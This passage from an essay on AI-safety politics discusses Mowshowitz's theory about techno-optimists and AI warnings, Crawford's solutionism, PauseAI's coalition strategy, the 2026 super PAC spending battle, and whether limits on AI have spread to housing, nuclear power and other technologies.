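Mowshowitz uses Covid as an example. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson suggested letting small groups of volunteers infect themselves under controlled conditions and then isolate. Cowen replied that governments can send only very blunt messages, so in practice the proposal would amount to letting the virus spread. Much of the argument over Covid did become a fight over whether to have more or fewer restrictions. But Mowshowitz notes that the public gradually learned some distinctions, such as that it is safer to meet outdoors than indoors. He credits people who kept supporting the sensible version of a rule while opposing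 the silly one.

If a single dial set the speed of progress in every field, including AI, Mowshowitz would turn it up about as far as it would go, although he thinks AI might kill everyone. He expects people in a prosperous society to make better decisions about AI, because they have more to protect and feel less desperate. He also thinks that if housing, energy and medicine were advancing quickly, optimists would be less likely to see AI as their last hope and more willing to be careful with it.

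The theory could also be partly true without making warnings a mistake. Suppose a campaign against superintelligence made regulators so cautious that 1% more people died each year for ten years. That would be about 6.2 million deaths, or 0.08% of everyone alive. The campaign would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. An optimist who thinks the risk is practically zero would count the extra deaths and see no benefit to offset them.

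Mowshowitz offers several trades to people who believe the theory. Both sides could discuss honestly whether it is true. People who fear AI could do more of their work privately with companies and officials, and get private support in return. They could ask for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable, instead of a slowdown. They could also campaign harder for housing, energy and medicine, if the optimists focused on those fields too and avoided discussing extinction rather than discussing it badly.

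### Does the theory excuse bad arguments?

Several readers thought he was being too kind. One commenter on Zvi's blog thought it more likely that Cowen and especially Andreessen were "doing normal motivated reasoning" and had settled on their conclusion long before looking at the arguments. Andreessen's firm has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, which could explain his position without any theory about what voters can understand.

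Another reader pointed out that Cowen makes careful distinctions on other subjects, such as immigration. Mowshowitz replied that the theory doesn't rule out all nuance, and that Cowen rightly expects a backlash if reformers go too far. That may be so, but if the theory can account for both blunt and careful arguments, it is hard to test from what people say.

A commenter on LessWrong thought the theory flatters the people who hold it. In early 2020 some health officials told the public that masks didn't work, when they could have said that masks were scarce and nurses needed them first. The commenter thought the public could have understood the longer message, and that the officials caused confusion by assuming otherwise. By the same reasoning, commentators who give up on careful arguments because nobody else makes them will also cause confusion.

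Voters also make exceptions regularly, often without noticing. One of Mowshowitz's readers observed that most people want governments to regulate superweapons and don't think of this as opposing progress. If voters come to see superintelligence as a weapon, a ban on it needn't affect how they feel about vaccines. This applies Holly Elmore's point about categories to politics.

Some people want faster progress in general, including in AI, for reasons that aren't tactical. Hanson would accept a future in which machines replace biological humans, because he regards the machines as our descendants. Mowshowitz had called this human extinction and changed the wording after Hanson objected, but a compromise over tactics would not settle their disagreement.

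### Safety as part of progress

Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, belongs to the progress movement, a group of writers and organisations that study how technological and economic progress happens and argue for more of it. In 2023 he urged fellow optimists to adopt "solutionism" about AI, which means admitting that the risks are real and working to solve them.

Crawford counts safety as one of the achievements of progress. Early cars had no turn signals, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands from working without shielding. At first, engineers and doctors learned from injuries, but over time people began to ask for tests before a product went on sale. Crawford thinks this change was good overall, although he agrees that too much caution has stunted nuclear power and delayed medicines.

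He also argues on political grounds that because the public is already worried about AI, optimists who dismiss the risks will lose credibility and somebody else will write the rules. He contrasts nuclear power, where he thinks regulators approved almost nothing for decades, with driverless cars, which American regulators let companies introduce step by step. In his view, optimists who want AI to be introduced the way driverless cars were have to help make it safe.

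In an essay later that year, Crawford criticised both effective altruism and e/acc. He found effective altruists' constant focus on what might go wrong "exhausting", and he blamed people influenced by the movement for the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI. He loved e/acc's ambition but thought it was little more than "memes and vibes", with no answer to hard questions about risk. He later added that the essay was really about e/acc and wasn't a case against worrying about extinction, and that he might have misread what happened at OpenAI.

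Crawford's position gives optimists a respectable way to discuss AI risk, but many worried people want much more. In the same issue of his newsletter, he endorsed a complaint that people were being asked to stop a major technology because of "pseudo-science", and said it summed up his view of calls to slow or pause AI. Solutionism works if researchers can solve the problem before it kills large numbers of people. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers can't do that at the present pace, so they see a halt as part of the solution. One reader complained that Crawford hadn't engaged with people who expect everyone to die. Crawford answered that he had written the essay for optimists who dismiss safety altogether.

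### Allies who don't love technology

Cowen once told people worried about AI that to succeed in politics, they should get car dealers in Republican states to sign their statements, because car dealers are influential in their districts. Mowshowitz thought this would not get anyone to take the problem seriously. By 2026, some campaigners had come to accept a similar idea.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, who work for PauseAI, explain why they think a movement is needed. At a conference they held in Brussels, a member of the European Parliament agreed with them but said she needed more public support. They think better briefings wouldn't have helped, because a politician who already believes the argument still has to spend time and favours on it while industry lobbyists push the other way, so she needs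 to hear from voters.

The people who already fear extinction are too few to provide that pressure. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw far more people. He calls these problems "symptoms" of a few unaccountable investors and executives controlling the technology. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction but would "take side roads to get to the destination".

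PauseAI lets people join whatever AI risk worries them, such as hacking or harm to democracy, as long as they want a pause. Its stated principle is "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires". The group avoids party politics and tells members that using AI is fine. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, has attracted artists angry about copyright, actors who want to protect their digital likenesses, and climate activists.

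According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, most people in the group consider themselves techno-optimists. This may have been more accurate when the group was smaller. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. He says the group brings every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction, but a reader replied that the British branch looked quite different.

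Such an alliance gives techno-optimists more supporters. Unions, parents and artists get the backing of scientific experts and a warning serious enough to make politicians listen. But these groups could easily end up disappointed, because a pause on frontier AI would do little about many of their complaints. PauseAI says almost all existing AI would stay legal under its proposal.

| Ally | Main complaint | Likely effect of a pause on frontier AI |
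|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | Image generators copy their work | Existing generators stay |
| Lorry drivers | Driverless lorries | Little, since these use narrow AI |
| Parents | Chatbots that harm children | Existing chatbots stay |
| Neighbours of data centres | Noise, water and electricity bills | Probably fewer new data centres |

If these allies stay, they will want something in return, such as a ban on driverless lorries or a tax on image generators. A techno-optimist may think the lorry ban would cause more road deaths. The commentator Anton Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement, fears that a movement trying to please everybody will drop the risk of extinction from its demands, because its supporters care least about that. McCoy answers that Congress will pass some sort of AI law anyway, and that people who stay out of politics will have no part in writing it.

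Da Rui and Fournes list "Luddite-coding", in which the public comes to see their movement as opposed to technology, among the ways it could fail. They think the damage would be reversible, but only slowly. They keep their distance from general hostility to AI, and PauseAI's central office can withdraw a national branch's right to use the name. The organisation's charter states, "We are not anti-technology." Under its growth strategy, however, members should not push away groups that don't share all its ideas. Both positions are sensible, but organisers must still decide, case by case, when an ally is too hostile to technology.

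Some evidence suggests that the approach can work. In February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with groups concerned about AI's present harms. Da Rui and Fournes say that about 300 people took part, and that many who had come because of those harms ended up supporting a pause of their own accord. But they were describing their own event while appealing for funds, and agreement at one march doesn't show that the groups would stay allied if a bill forced them to choose.

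Another danger comes from people the movement can't control. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane and other industry figures blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Transformer replies that decades of alarming messages about the climate have led to few attacks on oil executives, and suggests that organised politics gives angry people something better to do.

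### How the industry fought back

In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Its leaders warned of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and keep American workers from benefiting (Fortune, 2025). Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said the group would not hand the country's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers" (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

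This language fits Mowshowitz's theory fairly well, because it describes people who want to test frontier models as enemies of innovation. But the committee didn't try to win elections by praising progress. The Los Angeles Times reported that it planned to talk about jobs and immigration, even if its advertisements never mentioned AI.

Leading the Future, a committee funded by technology investors, mainly targeted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8 million against him, partly on advertisements attacking him for having worked at the technology company Palantir. The committee apparently expected his link to a technology company to turn voters against him, which suggests it didn't think they were techno-optimists.

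Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 by about 39% to 35%. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* warns against drawing broad conclusions from the result. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent well over twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had the retiring congressman's endorsement and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take instructions from either side's AI companies.

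Public First, the main group on the other side, supports stricter rules and received a $20 million pledge from Anthropic. The two networks' November results, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, are hard to compare.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
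| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races undecided |

Leading the Future has the higher win rate, but it backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom may not support its aims. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. The group reported no new donations in the quarter before the election (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

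NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. Public First's money therefore supports something close to an exception for AI, although much of it comes from Anthropic, which builds frontier models and may be better suited by safety rules than its rivals are. One reader of da Rui and Fournes passed on a related worry, that large companies might use public anger to get a regulator that protects them. Critics say American railways did this with the Interstate Commerce Commission.

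Many winning candidates campaigned against more than AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who won by campaigning against data centres and the technology industry. Senator Ed Markey promised so many subpoenas that chief executives would "need to plant new forests" for the paper. These politicians may vote with Public First's candidates on AI, but they have promised their voters a fight with an industry, and that promise doesn't require them to support faster drug trials.

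### Two statements with a narrow target

A public statement can hold such a coalition together if it makes only one demand. The October 2025 statement that Steve Bannon signed contained a single demand, a conditional ban on superintelligence, and opened with the claim that AI tools might bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They and Bannon would have struggled to agree on a longer document.

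The statement's requirement of strong public support should trouble a consistent techno-optimist. Even if scientists agreed superintelligence was safe, it would stay illegal as long as the public disliked it. Few optimists would accept that rule for genetically modified crops or nuclear reactors. They can answer that the public has a stronger claim to a veto over superintelligence than over a crop, because superintelligence would affect everyone and nobody could opt out.

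The title of a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also refers to the most capable AI systems rather than to technology in general, and Dario Amodei used almost the same phrase in September. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* covers many more subjects, including childhood, faith and self-government, but it too calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that improve health and prosperity. None of this wording would stop an opponent of technology from signing, but the optimists who signed can cite it when an ally asks for broader restrictions.

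### Did limits on AI spread to other technologies?

Several places that restricted AI in 2025 and 2026 loosened rules in other fields, which suggests that political caution about AI does not have to extend to other technologies. In autumn 2025 California's governor signed two bills by the state senator Scott Wiener within a fortnight. One made large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the other allowed taller blocks of flats near public transport. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, and in January 2026 it lifted its ban on building large nuclear reactors.

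The New York and California AI laws are also narrow. Janssen (2026) notes in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY Democrat* that they apply only to the largest AI companies. A start-up that uses AI to look for new drugs doesn't have to publish a safety plan under either law.

Donald Trump's White House doesn't fit the theory either. It has promoted AI and in May 2025 ordered regulators to approve nuclear reactors faster. But it suspended new federal permits for wind farms and cancelled almost $500 million of research on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the most widely used American Covid vaccines. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court, though he wanted Congress to leave state laws on child safety alone. By October 2026 his new Super Intelligence Force had commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity,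 and on whether people can keep control of the models. The administration's reasons for favouring some technologies and holding back others have little to do with progress in general.

These cases are a fairly weak test, because the state laws mostly require companies to publish and report information. They haven't stopped anyone from training a model. A binding limit on frontier AI would need a larger and angrier coalition, which might want more in return. The laws are also recent, and nobody can observe how many houses or reactors California and Illinois would have approved without them.

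However, caution has spread to areas related to AI. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres in 2026, and in October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. New York's record is mixed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's frontier AI law and has ordered the state's power authority to build a nuclear plant, but she also announced the moratorium on data centres and dropped her plan for driverless taxis. The AI law probably didn't cause her to drop the taxi plan, since taxi drivers were fighting driverless cars long before anyone proposed a law on frontier AI.

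American institutions also make the blunter measures easier. Hunt pointed out that an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. It must also pass the House, and the president can veto it. A city council can refuse a data centre in one evening. A coalition that agrees on little except its dislike of AI companies will therefore find it easier to block a building than to pass a careful law about the models trained there. Techno-optimists have reason to worry about that even if the single dial doesn't exist, because neighbours who learn to block a data centre can use the same hearings to stop a power line or a block of flats.
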